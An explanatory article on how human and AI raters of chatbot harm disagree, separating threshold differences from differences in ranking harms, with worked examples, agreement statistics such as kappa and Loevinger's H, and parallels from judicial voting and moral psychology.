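# Rater disagreement about AI safety: the order of harms and the line for "unsafe"

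## How raters judge harm, and two ways they can disagree

Developers of AI chatbots pay people to judge how harmful the chatbots' responses are, and increasingly they have other AI models do the same. A rater is any person or model that makes these judgments. Developers use the judgments to train chatbots to avoid harmful responses, to build filters that block them, and to measure how many still get through.

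Raters often disagree. Sometimes they disagree about which responses are worse than others. Other times they agree on the order but disagree about how bad a response must be to count as unsafe. A single figure for agreement between raters usually combines both kinds of disagreement.

### Four answers to one question

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how it would rob someone on the streets of New York. Three raters, Ruth, Karl and Inge, read four possible answers, rank them from 1 (least harmful) to 4 (most harmful), and mark each one safe or unsafe.

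| Answer | Ruth | Karl | Inge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: declines to help | 1, safe | 1, safe | 1, safe |
| B: suggests a time of day and a secluded spot | 2, unsafe | 2, safe | 4, unsafe |
| C: suggests getting the victim alone and approaching unseen and unheard | 3, unsafe | 3, safe | 3, safe |
| D: gives a plan, from picking a wealthy target and learning their routine to demanding the money | 4, unsafe | 4, unsafe | 2, safe |

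Ruth and Karl rank the answers in the same order, so they always agree on which of any two is worse. Yet Ruth marks three answers unsafe and Karl marks one. We can picture harm severity, meaning how harmful a response is, as a position on a scale. Each rater has a threshold, the point on that scale above which they call a response "unsafe". Ruth's threshold lies between A and B, and Karl's between C and D. They have a threshold disagreement, in which Ruth is the strict rater (low threshold, flags many answers) and Karl is the lenient one (high threshold, flags few).

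Inge thinks the plan in D is like something from a crime film and would get the robber arrested, while a person could use the advice in B tonight, so she ranks B as the most harmful. She and Karl have an ordering disagreement, meaning they differ on which of two responses is more harmful. We can't detect this by counting flags, since each of them flags one answer. Karl also couldn't match Inge's labels by becoming stricter, because on his ranking any threshold low enough to flag B would also flag C and D.

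The raters and answer A are invented, but the rest is real. Atil, Gupta and colleagues (*Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, 2025) put the robbery question to three small language models, and B, C and D paraphrase the replies. A pair of students ranked those replies as Ruth and Karl do, and so did two larger models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A third larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, ranked them in the reverse order, as Inge does. Atil and colleagues describe this as a type of leniency, but that seems the wrong word. Raters could give a 0 to any harmless reply, and Llama gave none, like all the other raters, so it differed from them in how it ordered the replies but not in where it drew the line.

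The difference matters because an organisation can settle a threshold disagreement by choosing a line. It can adopt Ruth's threshold, Karl's, or one in between, and each makes sense given the ranking Ruth and Karl share. Choosing a line doesn't settle whether B is worse than D. For that, somebody has to decide what makes an answer about robbery harmful.

### Comparison labels and absolute labels

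Developers collect judgments in two main formats. A comparison label records which of two responses a rater finds more harmful. An absolute label is a judgment of one response on its own, such as "safe" or "unsafe", or a score on a fixed scale.

Comparison labels mostly go into reward models. A reward model gives each response a numerical score, and developers then train the chatbot to produce responses that score well, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. To fit the reward model they usually assume the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a rater prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

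$$P(y^+ \text{ preferred to } y^-) = \sigma\big(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the user's prompt, $y^+$ the response the rater chose, $y^-$ the one the rater rejected, and $r$ the score. The function $\sigma$ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability, which is one half when the scores are equal and nearly one when the chosen response scores much higher. Training adjusts $r$ to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. When raters judge harm, they choose the less harmful response.

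The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this procedure needs only correctly ordered pairs, not absolute labels. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers generally train on rankings and often keep ratings only as supplementary data. Some early projects asked raters how strongly they preferred a response, on an eight-point scale, but reduced each rating to a win or loss before training. Lambert also stresses that the chosen response need not be good, only preferred to the alternatives shown, so a pair of dangerous responses still yields a winner.

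Developers use absolute labels to train safety classifiers, models that judge whether a prompt or a response is safe. A classifier can run as a filter between the chatbot and the user, but customers want the line for "unsafe" in different places. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) describes a classifier that addresses this with a middle label, "controversial", between "safe" and "unsafe". The team found examples for this label by training a stricter and a looser version of the classifier and taking the cases on which they disagreed. Users can run the classifier in a strict mode, which counts controversial material as unsafe, or a loose mode, which counts it as safe.

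The same classifier can look good or mediocre depending on whether its line for "unsafe" matches the one behind the test labels. On Aegis, a public test set of user prompts, the largest Qwen3Guard model had an F1 score of 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode. (F1 runs to 100 and penalises both missed harms and false alarms.) On another set, ToxicChat, loose mode scored higher, with 82.8 against 68.9 for strict mode.

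Some datasets hold both formats. For Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *BeaverTails*, more than 70 crowdworkers judged answers to provocative questions in two stages. They first checked each answer against 14 categories of harm and labelled it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. Then they ranked the answers to each question by harmlessness. The safe/unsafe labels trained a classifier. The rankings, together with those labels, trained what Ji and colleagues call a cost model, which gives higher numbers to more harmful answers. Its training objective has two parts. One is the Bradley–Terry term above, applied to harm. The other takes single answers:

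$$-\log \sigma\big(C(\tau)\cdot s(\tau)\big)$$

where $C(\tau)$ is the cost of an answer (read together with its question) and $s(\tau)$ is $+1$ if the crowdworkers labelled it unsafe and $-1$ if they labelled it safe. This term is small when unsafe answers have positive costs and safe ones negative costs. So the comparisons arrange the answers along a scale, and the absolute labels fix where on that scale zero, the line for "unsafe", falls. On held-out data the model put 95.62% of answers on the right side of zero and ordered 74.37% of pairs correctly.

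An absolute label can also have more than two values. For example, the sibling dataset in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) has three levels of harm, from minor to severe.

### From perception to label

Raters judge an item in two steps and can disagree at either, according to a simple model in *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error* (Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues, 2023). A rater first perceives how strongly the item has the quality in question, then turns that perception into the label, score or comparison the task asks for. The paper's running example is the toxicity of online comments, but the model isn't specific to toxicity.

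For the perception, the model treats an item as a long list of observable features $X_1, X_2, \dots$ (the number of swear words, say). Each rater attaches a personal weight $\omega_k$ to each feature, and the strength the rater perceives is the weighted sum

$$\theta = \sum_k X_k\,\omega_k$$

Two people can notice the same things in a comment and still assign it different values of $\theta$, because one thinks swearing matters and the other does not. Narimanzadeh and colleagues call this definitional subjectivity. Clear instructions reduce it but cannot remove it, because no set of rules covers every feature that somebody might care about.

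Differences at the later step are called translational subjectivity. A rater who must answer "toxic or not" checks $\theta$ against a personal threshold, and these thresholds vary between raters, which the paper calls "diversity in threshold". A rater who must compare two items perceives a $\theta$ for each and reports the larger, without using a threshold. Narimanzadeh and colleagues recommend comparisons partly for that reason, and they support the recommendation with simulations. But when the two strengths differ by less than some small gap, the rater cannot reliably tell them apart, which the paper calls "ambiguity in comparison".

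On the simplest reading, Ruth and Karl agree on how harmful each of the four answers is but turn that judgment into ratings differently. Inge gives more weight to whether the advice would work, while Ruth and Karl give more weight to how much advice there is.

Definitional differences do not always produce ordering disagreements, nor do translational differences always produce threshold disagreements. Suppose Ruth and Karl had the same threshold, but Ruth gave more weight to the fact that an answer assists a street crime. Answers B, C and D share that feature, so all three would move up her scale by the same amount. She would flag more answers but rank them in the same order, and nobody could tell her apart from a rater with a low threshold using these labels alone. The difference would appear only in a more varied batch. If answers about robbery were mixed with answers about medicine, she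 and Karl would start to rank them differently. A shared order within one topic is therefore weak evidence of a shared order across topics.

Studies of AI safety rating have found both kinds of disagreement. *StereoTales* (2026) had 23 AI models score the harmfulness of 1,580 stereotype associations. Model families differed in overall harshness but showed little sign of disagreeing about which attributes deserved higher scores, which is close to a pure difference in level. *Annotation alignment* (Movva, Koh and Pierson, 2024) compared GPT-4 with 112 people who had all labelled the same 350 chatbot conversations. GPT-4 passed 27 conversations that most of the people had marked unsafe, typically ones in which the chatbot gave bland advice on a medical, legal or personal matter. It also flagged 21 that most of the people had marked safe, usually because of a stereotype or a mild reply to a hateful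 remark. Making GPT-4 stricter might correct some of the 27, but it would still flag the other 21, so this disagreement is not only about level.

The two kinds of disagreement often occur together. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 AI answers to people in mental distress. The psychiatrists' scores differed in consistent directions, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale, which looks like a difference in strictness. But in interviews they also described different priorities. One put safety first, another keeping the person engaged, and the third cultural context. Subtracting each psychiatrist's average score would remove the difference in strictness but not the difference in priorities.

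None of this explains why a rater has a particular threshold or set of weights. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, list three possible reasons for disagreement: a rater may have misunderstood the task, the written policy may be vague, or the raters may hold different values. Better training helps with misunderstanding, clearer wording helps with vagueness, and a conflict of values calls for deliberation about whose views to accommodate. Developers who just take a majority vote treat all three alike. Any of the three could make a rater strict or change the rater's order of harms, so knowing whether raters disagree about the threshold or the order narrows down the remedy but doesn't settle it. Oesterling and colleagues concede that vagueness and values are often hard to separate, because making a vague policy precise usually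 means taking a side.

### Measures of agreement

Three statistics are common in this literature. Percent agreement is the share of responses to which two raters give the same label. It is easy to understand, but it makes raters look more consistent than they are when one label is rare. Two raters who mark nearly every response safe will agree nearly all the time, even if they never flag the same response.

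Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how far the agreement exceeds what would be expected if each rater kept their own proportion of "unsafe" labels but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

Rank correlation compares the orders in which two raters put the responses. It is 1 when the orders are the same, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It doesn't use the raters' labels, so it doesn't depend on where either rater draws the line for "unsafe".

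In the robbery example, Ruth agrees with Karl and with Inge on two of four answers each, and kappa is the same for both pairs. Only the rank correlation differs, since it is perfect for Ruth and Karl but weak for Ruth and Inge.

All three measures can be calculated from *DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a test of how language models treat disabled people. Pairs of raters, drawn from a group of four, labelled 525 responses as harmful or safe. They agreed on about 73% of them, but kappa averaged only 0.31, because most of the responses were safe and a lot of agreement would be expected by chance. The same four people also scored the prompts for harmfulness from 1 to 5. Their median scores ranged from 2 to 4, yet they put the categories of harm in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.99. Different thresholds may not fully explain the low kappa, because the raters may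 well have disagreed about the order of individual responses too. The 0.99 correlation doesn't rule this out, since it compares category averages for prompts, which can hide many disagreements over single items.

The *BeaverTails* figures seem to point the opposite way. Crowdworkers agreed on 81.68% of safety labels but only 60.91% of harmlessness comparisons, as if they agreed more about what counts as unsafe than about which answers are worse. Part of the gap probably comes from close calls. Two plainly dangerous answers are easy to label but hard to rank, and raters who have to pick one will often pick differently even when their views don't really differ.

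## Telling a threshold difference from an ordering difference

Ruth, Karl and Inge both ranked and labelled the robbery answers, which made it easy to see how they disagreed. Often only the safe/unsafe labels are available. Labels alone can sometimes prove that two raters order harms differently, but never that they order them the same way.

### Nested unsafe sets and crossing pairs

Suppose that all raters share one order of harms and differ only in their thresholds. Write $u(x)$ for the harm severity of response $x$ and $t_r$ for the threshold of rater $r$. Then

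$$r \text{ flags } x \text{ exactly when } u(x) > t_r$$

Suppose a strict rater has threshold $t_1$ and a lenient rater has a higher threshold $t_2$. Any response the lenient rater flags has a harm severity above $t_2$, which is also above $t_1$, so the strict rater flags it too. The lenient rater's unsafe set is therefore nested inside the strict rater's, which can also include responses that the lenient rater passes.

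A crossing pair breaks this pattern. It is a pair of responses, $x$ and $y$, where one rater flags only $x$ and another flags only $y$. Under the model, the first rater's labels imply $u(x) > t_1 \ge u(y)$, so $x$ is more harmful. The second rater's labels imply $u(y) > t_2 \ge u(x)$, so $y$ is more harmful. These contradict each other, so if raters never mislabel a response, one crossing pair is enough to refute a shared order. We can find such a pair without knowing anyone's ranking. Karl and Inge have one, because Karl flags only answer D and Inge flags only answer B.

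Nested unsafe sets show at most that a shared order could explain the labels. Ruth flags answers B, C and D, and Inge flags only B, so their unsafe sets are nested. Yet Inge ranks B as the most harmful answer, and Ruth ranks it as less harmful than C and D. Labels contain no information about how a rater orders answers on the same side of the line. A rater who flags everything or nothing has an unsafe set that nests with everyone else's.

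This test comes from the Guttman scale, which Louis Guttman described in 1944 as a way to analyse questionnaires. In a common illustration, people say whether they would accept immigrants as residents of their country, of their town, of their neighbourhood, as next-door neighbours, and as their child's spouse. The answers form a perfect Guttman scale if everyone who accepts one kind of contact also accepts all the more distant kinds. Then, for any two people, one accepts everything the other does, and perhaps more.

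This is the nesting condition applied to every pair of raters, with raters in place of respondents and AI responses in place of questions. When every pair passes, ranking the responses by how many raters flag each one gives an order that fits all the labels. Perfect Guttman scales are rare in practice, so it helps to measure how far a set of labels falls short of one.

### Ten responses and three raters

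Suppose ten responses run from 1 (least harmful) to 10 (most harmful), and three raters mark the ones they consider unsafe (U).

| Rater | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | | | U | U | U | U | U | U | U |
| B | | | | | | | | U | U | U |
| C | | U | U | | | U | U | U | U | U |

Raters A and B both follow the ranking, but A is strict and B is lenient. Rater C flags as many responses as A, but passes responses 4 and 5 while flagging 2 and 3.

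A agrees with B on six of the ten responses (1 to 3 and 8 to 10). A also agrees with C on six (1 and 6 to 10). Percent agreement is 60% for both pairs, so it does not distinguish them.

Cohen's kappa differs between the two pairs. A flags 70% of the responses and B flags 30%, so they would agree by chance on $0.7 \times 0.3 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.42$ of them, and kappa is $(0.60 - 0.42)/(1 - 0.42) = 0.31$. A and C each flag 70%, so chance agreement is 0.58 and kappa is $(0.60 - 0.58)/(1 - 0.58) = 0.05$. But 0.31, which was also the average in *DisaBench*, still looks like poor agreement, even though A and B follow the same ranking.

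We count crossing pairs by multiplying the number of responses that only one rater flags by the number that only the other flags. A flags four responses that B passes, and B flags none that A passes, so A and B have 4 × 0 = 0 crossing pairs. A flags responses 4 and 5, which C passes, and C flags responses 2 and 3, which A passes, so A and C have 2 × 2 = 4.

Two raters' flag rates limit how high their kappa can be. B flags three responses and A flags seven, so A must flag at least four that B does not. *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score* (2020) calls this unavoidable part of the disagreement "marginally forced disagreement." It accounts for all of the disagreement between A and B, who could not have agreed on more than 60% of the responses or had a kappa above 0.31. None of the disagreement between A and C is forced, because they have equal flag rates and could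 have agreed on all ten responses, for a kappa of 1.

A general version of this limit appears in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025). The paper derives it for two decision makers who differ in accuracy, but the algebra holds for any two sets of yes/no labels. If the flag rates differ by $g$, then

$$\kappa \le \frac{(1-g)^2}{1+g^2}$$

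For A and B, $g$ is 0.4 and the limit on kappa is 0.31, which they reach. Two raters with the same order can't have a kappa above 0.62 even if their flag rates differ by only 20 percentage points, or above 0.80 if the rates differ by 10 points.

An obvious correction is to divide kappa by the highest value the flag rates allow. Jacob Cohen, who introduced kappa in 1960, recommended doing so himself, according to *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022), which adds that researchers seem to have largely forgotten the advice. In the example, the corrected figures are far apart:

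| Raters | Agreement | Kappa | Highest possible kappa | Kappa ÷ highest | Crossing pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 60% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1 | 0 |
| A and C | 60% | 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 4 |
| B and C | 60% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 1 | 0 |

A little algebra shows why the division works. Let $a$ be the share of responses that both raters flag, $b$ the share that only the stricter rater flags, $c$ the share that only the more lenient one flags, and $d$ the share that neither flags. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two flag rates, with the stricter rater's first, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the shares each rater passes. Warrens (2008), in *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables*, gives kappa as

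$$\kappa = \frac{2(ad - bc)}{p_1 q_2 + p_2 q_1}$$

The flag rates fix the bottom of this fraction, and they limit $ad - bc$ on the top to at most $p_2 q_1$. Dividing kappa by its maximum therefore leaves

$$H = \frac{ad - bc}{p_2 q_1} = 1 - \frac{c}{p_2 q_1}$$

This is Loevinger's $H$, a coefficient that psychologists use to check whether test questions form a scale. The last form, which is the easiest to interpret, compares $c$, the share of responses that only the lenient rater flags, with $p_2 q_1$, the share we would expect if the two raters' labels were unrelated. Under the nesting condition, the lenient rater flags nothing that the strict one passes, so $c$ is 0 and $H$ is 1. A and C flag responses at equal rates, so either can be treated as the lenient rater. If we choose C, $c$ is 20%, $p_2 q_1$ is 21%, and $H$ is 0.05.

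Warrens warns against using $H$ as a measure of agreement, because it can equal 1 even when raters have different flag rates and so do not agree. A and B have an $H$ of 1 but give opposite labels to four responses, and a developer deciding whether to block response 5 still has to choose between them. Two sets of labels can be strongly associated without agreeing, a point that *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* also traces to Cohen. Kappa and $H$ are best reported together, because when kappa is low, a high $H$ suggests a threshold disagreement and a low $H$ suggests an ordering disagreement.

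The last row of the table shows that $H$ can easily miss a difference in ordering. B and C have nested unsafe sets and an $H$ of 1, although C does not follow B's ranking. B flags only the three worst responses, and C flags those too, so comparing their labels cannot reveal C's unusual choices among the remaining responses. Those choices show up only in the comparison with A, whose line falls among the responses that C treats differently.

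### Crossing pairs among judges

Economists who study judges make the same assumption of a shared order, which they call monotonicity. *Leniency Designs* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár, 2025) explains the method that uses it. Courts, patent offices and hospitals often assign cases to decision-makers more or less at random, so researchers can use the differences between strict and lenient decision-makers to estimate the effect of a prison sentence, a patent or a treatment on the person or firm that receives it.

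When only one judge decides each case, nobody can observe a crossing pair. Sigstad, in *Monotonicity among Judges* (2026), therefore studied courts in which several judges vote on the same case. Sigstad ranked the judges on each panel by how often they voted with the prosecution, then looked for cases in which a judge voted for the harsher outcome and a generally stricter colleague voted against it. This happened in 35% of the disputed cases in the São Paulo Appeal Court, 42% in the US Supreme Court and 49% in the Brazilian Superior Court, though the last figure comes from only 76 cases.

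The strict form of the shared-order assumption often fails, but a weaker form holds much more often. Judges who vote for the tougher outcome are usually still stricter on average than those who vote against it, according to BI Norwegian Business School's research summary *Are strict judges always strict?* (2026). Sigstad found that this weaker condition failed in 11% of cases in the São Paulo court, 9% in the Brazilian Superior Court and 4% in the US Supreme Court. An order can therefore help predict who will be harsher even when many individual cases contradict it.

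Just a few cases can make two judges' orderings appear to contradict each other. Castro and Coelho, a pair of judges in São Paulo, decided 59 cases together and voted the same way in 83% of them. Coelho was harsher in 14% (about eight cases) and Castro in 3% (about two). Pairing each of the eight with each of the two gives sixteen crossing pairs, all of which depend on the two cases where Castro was harsher. Castro may really see those two cases as worse than the other eight, or might have voted differently on another day.

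### Allowing for noise

A more realistic model replaces the sharp threshold with a probability. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) models safety scores this way. In this model, each rater perceives harm severity in their own way, and as the severity they perceive rises, their chance of giving at least a given score never falls.

If raters sometimes make mistakes, some crossing pairs will appear even when the raters share an order. These are most likely when two raters have similar thresholds and the responses lie close to both. Crossing pairs between a very strict rater and a very lenient one are better evidence that their orders differ, because under a shared order the lenient rater should hardly ever flag something the strict one passes.

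The most direct check is to have each rater label the same responses many times. If raters share an order of harms that puts $x$ above $y$, every rater should flag $x$ at least as often as $y$ in the long run. If one rater flags $x$ 45 times out of 50 and $y$ 10 times out of 50, while another does the reverse, random slips are very unlikely to explain the difference. Repeated labeling is practical when the rater is an AI model, but people cost more and may remember their earlier answers.

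With fewer repeats, researchers can use measures designed to separate the order from the threshold. One is the tetrachoric correlation, which assumes that each rater perceives the harm severity of a response as a number and flags the response if that number exceeds a cut-off. It also assumes that the two raters' numbers follow a joint normal distribution. Researchers set each cut-off to match the rater's flag rate, then find what correlation between the two sets of numbers would reproduce the labels. Because the cut-offs account for the flag rates, the correlation describes how similarly the raters perceive the responses.

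The tetrachoric correlation is 1 for A and B and about 0.08 for A and C. The first figure is less certain than it looks, because the estimate goes to 1 whenever there is no response that only the lenient rater flagged, and with ten responses that could easily happen by chance. The method also assumes a normal distribution, which nobody can check from a single table of yes/no labels.

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) works when one side of the comparison has scores or a full ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen flagged response ranks above a randomly chosen unflagged one. It is 1 if the flags follow the ranking perfectly, wherever the rater draws the line, and 0.5 if they are unrelated to it.

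A and B both have an AUC of 1 against the ranking from 1 to 10. C flags seven responses and passes three, which gives 21 pairs. The flagged response is ranked worse in 17 of them, for an AUC of 0.81, and the other four are the same crossing pairs as before. An AUC of 0.81 looks much better than an $H$ of 0.05 because the ranking contains information that A's labels leave out. C agrees with the ranking that responses 6 to 10 are worse than 4 and 5, but A flags all seven, so comparing C's labels with A's misses this agreement.

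Mishra and colleagues argue that AUC and the rank correlation Kendall's tau do not capture well how raters respond to harm severity on a scale with many levels. They propose using two measures together. One measures whether responses are more likely to be real violations at each higher score a rater gives, and the other measures whether the scores separate violations from everything else. A rater can do well on one and badly on the other, for instance by telling clear violations from harmless responses but using the scores in between almost at random.

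Noise lowers all of these measures, just as an ordering difference does. To tell the two apart, we need to know how consistently each rater labels the same responses. Suppose two raters relabel the same responses a month later, and each rater's old and new labels have a tetrachoric correlation of 0.8. If the two share an order and make independent errors, the correlation between their labels should also be about 0.8. A correlation of 0.5 would suggest a real difference in how they order the responses. Estimating thresholds from noisy labels requires a fuller statistical model, as well as repeated or overlapping labels.

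### Level noise and pattern noise

A similar split is well known outside AI research. *Noise*, a 2021 book by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein about unwanted variation in human judgment, describes a study of criminal sentencing in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years on average. The book divides such variation into three parts.

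Level noise is the difference between judges' averages, as when one judge gives longer sentences overall. Pattern noise is the variation that remains after accounting for those averages, because judges react differently to particular cases. Two judges ranking ten cases by deserved punishment would produce different rankings, perhaps because one cares more about repeat offending and the other about vulnerable victims. Occasion noise is the variation within one judge, who may decide the same case differently when tired or in a hurry.

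For safety scores we can write this as

$$\text{score}_{ri} = \mu + s_i + \ell_r + p_{ri} + e_{ri}$$

where $\mu$ is the overall average, $s_i$ is how far response $i$ lies above or below it, $\ell_r$ is the general strictness of rater $r$, $p_{ri}$ is that rater's particular reaction to that response, and $e_{ri}$ is the slip on that occasion. The spread of $\ell_r$ is level noise, the spread of $p_{ri}$ is pattern noise and the spread of $e_{ri}$ is occasion noise. If each rater scores each response only once, we can't separate the last two.

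The intraclass correlation, a common measure of agreement for scores, has two versions that use this split. Both give the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses, but they count the rest differently:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2} \qquad \text{absolute agreement} = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_\ell^2 + \sigma_p^2 + \sigma_e^2}$$

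Each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the matching term above. Differences in level between raters lower only the absolute-agreement version. If one rater gives four responses the scores 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, consistency is 1 and absolute agreement is 0.77. A large gap between the two versions suggests level noise. If both are low, the raters differ in their patterns or are erratic.

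Level noise corresponds only loosely to threshold disagreement, and pattern noise only loosely to ordering disagreement. Suppose one rater scores three responses 1, 2 and 3, and another scores them 1, 3 and 5. They order the responses identically, but the second rater spreads the scores out more, and the calculation counts part of that difference as pattern noise. Safe/unsafe labels cause a bigger problem. If we code A's and B's labels as ones and zeros, the consistency version of the intraclass correlation is only 0.43, even though A and B follow the same ranking. Their difference in threshold changes four labels and leaves six alone, so it doesn't look like a constant shift. The intraclass correlation is therefore a poor guide to the type of disagreement unless raters use a scale with several levels.

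Sibony and Sunstein write that pattern noise is in many cases the largest of the three kinds of noise. If that were true of safety ratings, choosing a common threshold would remove only a minor part of the disagreement. But pattern noise also includes differences in how raters spread their scores, which weakens the finding as evidence that raters order harms differently. In the book, they also expect level noise to dominate in some cases, such as asylum decisions, so the amounts of level and pattern noise need to be measured in safety ratings themselves.

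### Strict on sexual content, lenient on violence

Some raters are strict about one type of harm and lenient about another. In a baseball parallel from an Econlib discussion of *Noise*, one umpire calls a close pitch a strike if it is a fastball but a ball if it is a curveball, and another does the opposite. It is hard to say whether raters like this differ in their thresholds or in their order of harms.

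Suppose Dora and Emil label five sexual responses, S1 to S5, and five violent ones, V1 to V5. The numbers give the order of harm within each category, and both raters accept that order.

| Rater | Sexual responses flagged | Violent responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dora | S2, S3, S4, S5 | V4, V5 |
| Emil | S4, S5 | V2, V3, V4, V5 |

Within each category, the unsafe sets are nested and $H$ is 1. This looks like two threshold disagreements, with Dora stricter on sexual content and Emil stricter on violence. When we pool the categories, the labels look like an ordering disagreement. There are four crossing pairs. For example, Dora flags S3 but not V3, and Emil flags V3 but not S3. Each rater flags six of the ten responses, so kappa could have been 1, but kappa and $H$ are both 0.17.

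Both descriptions fit the labels perfectly. We can give each rater $r$ a separate threshold for each category $k$, so that $r$ flags a response when

$$u(x) > t_{r,k}$$

Or we can give each rater a single threshold but let them see a whole category as more or less harmful by some amount $w_{r,k}$, so that $r$ flags a response when

$$u(x) + w_{r,k} > t_r$$

If $t_{r,k} = t_r - w_{r,k}$, the two rules produce exactly the same labels. Collecting more safe/unsafe labels will never show which is right.

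Comparison labels across the categories can tell a threshold difference from an ordering difference. Crossing pairs, such as S3 and V3, work best. If Dora finds S3 more harmful and Emil finds V3 more harmful, they have an ordering disagreement. If both choose the same response, they agree about the harm but apply different lines to the two categories. Dora might think that S3 does less harm than V3 but that a general-purpose chatbot should avoid sexual content anyway. The question has to be about harm, because a rater who hears "which is worse?" may choose whichever response breaks a rule. Raters also need to compare several pairs, since they may find S3 and V3 about equally harmful.

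Scores for each type of harm would also help. Mishra and colleagues assume that harm severity is a single scale, but note that their measures can be applied to each dimension if raters score each one separately. Those scores would show whether raters agree within a category, but not how they weigh one category against another.

Category-specific thresholds produce crossing pairs only when each rater is stricter than the other about some category. If Dora were stricter than Emil about both categories, but by a wider margin for sexual content, her unsafe set would contain all of his. The labels would then fit a simple threshold disagreement, and the difference in margins would be easy to miss.

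Checking whether strict raters are strict in every category can miss disagreements about order, as the research on judges shows. If judges share an order, those who are strict about drug crimes should also be strict about property crimes, and economists often test for this. Sigstad ran the test on the votes from São Paulo and the US Supreme Court as if each judge had decided separate cases. Every time, judges who were stricter in one type of case tended to be stricter in the others, so the test found no problem, even though direct comparisons had shown that judges often broke the shared order. Some of those violations probably came from differences among cases of the same type, and others from chance.

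The same can happen with safety categories. "Sexual content" covers both sex education and sexual abuse, and two raters may set different thresholds for each. Splitting the category would remove some crossing pairs, but if every response had its own category, separate thresholds would fit any labels and explain nothing. Researchers can check for this by fitting the thresholds on some responses and testing whether they predict each rater's labels on the rest. Studies of hate speech have used fitted models to measure category effects of this kind.

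The distinction matters more for a reward model than for a filter. A filter that only has to block or allow responses can have one line for sexual content and another for violence, so its developers don't have to decide whether S3 is worse than V3. A reward model scores all responses on one scale, so if Dora and Emil disagree about S3 and V3, the training data will push the model towards one of their answers or a mixture of the two.

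## Evidence from moral psychology: shared rankings of wrongs, varying penalties

Psychologists and legal scholars have long asked whether ordinary people agree about what wrongdoers deserve. Two people may both think robbery is worse than burglary, but one would send the robber to prison for two years and the other for ten. Ruth and Karl have this kind of disagreement about safety labels. When people disagree about which crime is worse, their disagreement is like the one between Karl and Inge.

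In a 1982 discussion of criminal sentencing, John Monahan granted that people might agree on which crimes do more harm, but thought they differed greatly on how much harm each one does. Monahan also doubted that people agree even on which offenders are more culpable. Jones, Robinson and Kurzban quote this passage in *The Origins of Shared Intuitions of Justice* (2007) as an example of a common mistake. They accept that people disagree about how much punishment offenders deserve, but argue that people agree closely on which offenders deserve more punishment than others.

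### Twenty-four crimes in order

Their main evidence comes from *Concordance and Conflict in Intuitions of Justice* (2007), in which Robinson and Kurzban asked people to rank 24 short descriptions of acts by a man called John according to how much punishment he deserved. In one of the mildest, John takes two whole pies from an all-you-can-eat buffet for a friend, against the posted rules. In one of the worst, he kidnaps, rapes and tortures an eight-year-old girl, then strangles her after her parents have paid the ransom. According to Orin Kerr's review in Jotwell (2010), the rest included thefts, assaults, robberies and killings, some of which raised questions of self-defence, duress or insanity.

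Robinson and Kurzban measured agreement with Kendall's $W$, which extends rank correlation to any number of people. If $m$ people rank $n$ cases, let $R_i$ be the sum of the ranks that case $i$ receives and $\bar R$ the average of these sums. Then

$$W = \frac{12\sum_i (R_i - \bar R)^2}{m^2(n^3 - n)}$$

When everyone gives the same order, the sums are as far apart as possible and $W$ is 1. When the orders are unrelated, the sums are nearly equal and $W$ is close to 0. In a large group, $W$ is almost the same as the average rank correlation between two people.

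$W$ was 0.95 for the 24 crimes. Jones and colleagues point out that it is about the same when people compare the brightness of groups of spots. $W$ was 0.52 when readers of travel magazines ranked eight destinations, and only 0.095 when economists ranked the top twenty journals in their field.

Slobogin and Brinkley-Rubinstein (2013), in *Putting Desert in Its Place*, tested the result independently by giving 12 of the 24 scenarios to 264 people online. They found a coefficient of 0.836. (They give the original figure as 0.88, not 0.95, but either would be very high.) In the 1970s, Graeme Newman had also found broadly similar rankings of wrongs across six cultures.

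These coefficients are less impressive than they look, because $W$ depends heavily on how far apart the cases are. Suppose people agreed only on four broad groups of six crimes, from petty to horrific, and ordered the six crimes within each group at random. If $d$ is the difference between the ranks that two people give a case, their rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n^3 - n}$$

If two people sorted the 24 cases into the same four levels of seriousness, six to a level, but ordered the cases within each level at random, the expected $\sum d^2$ between their rankings would be 35 per level, or 140 in total. That gives a $\rho$ of $1 - 840/13{,}800$, or 0.94. People could therefore produce a $W$ close to the published one while agreeing only on the four levels. The comparison with economists is also a little unfair, since the top twenty journals are probably much closer in quality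 than pie theft and child murder are in blameworthiness.

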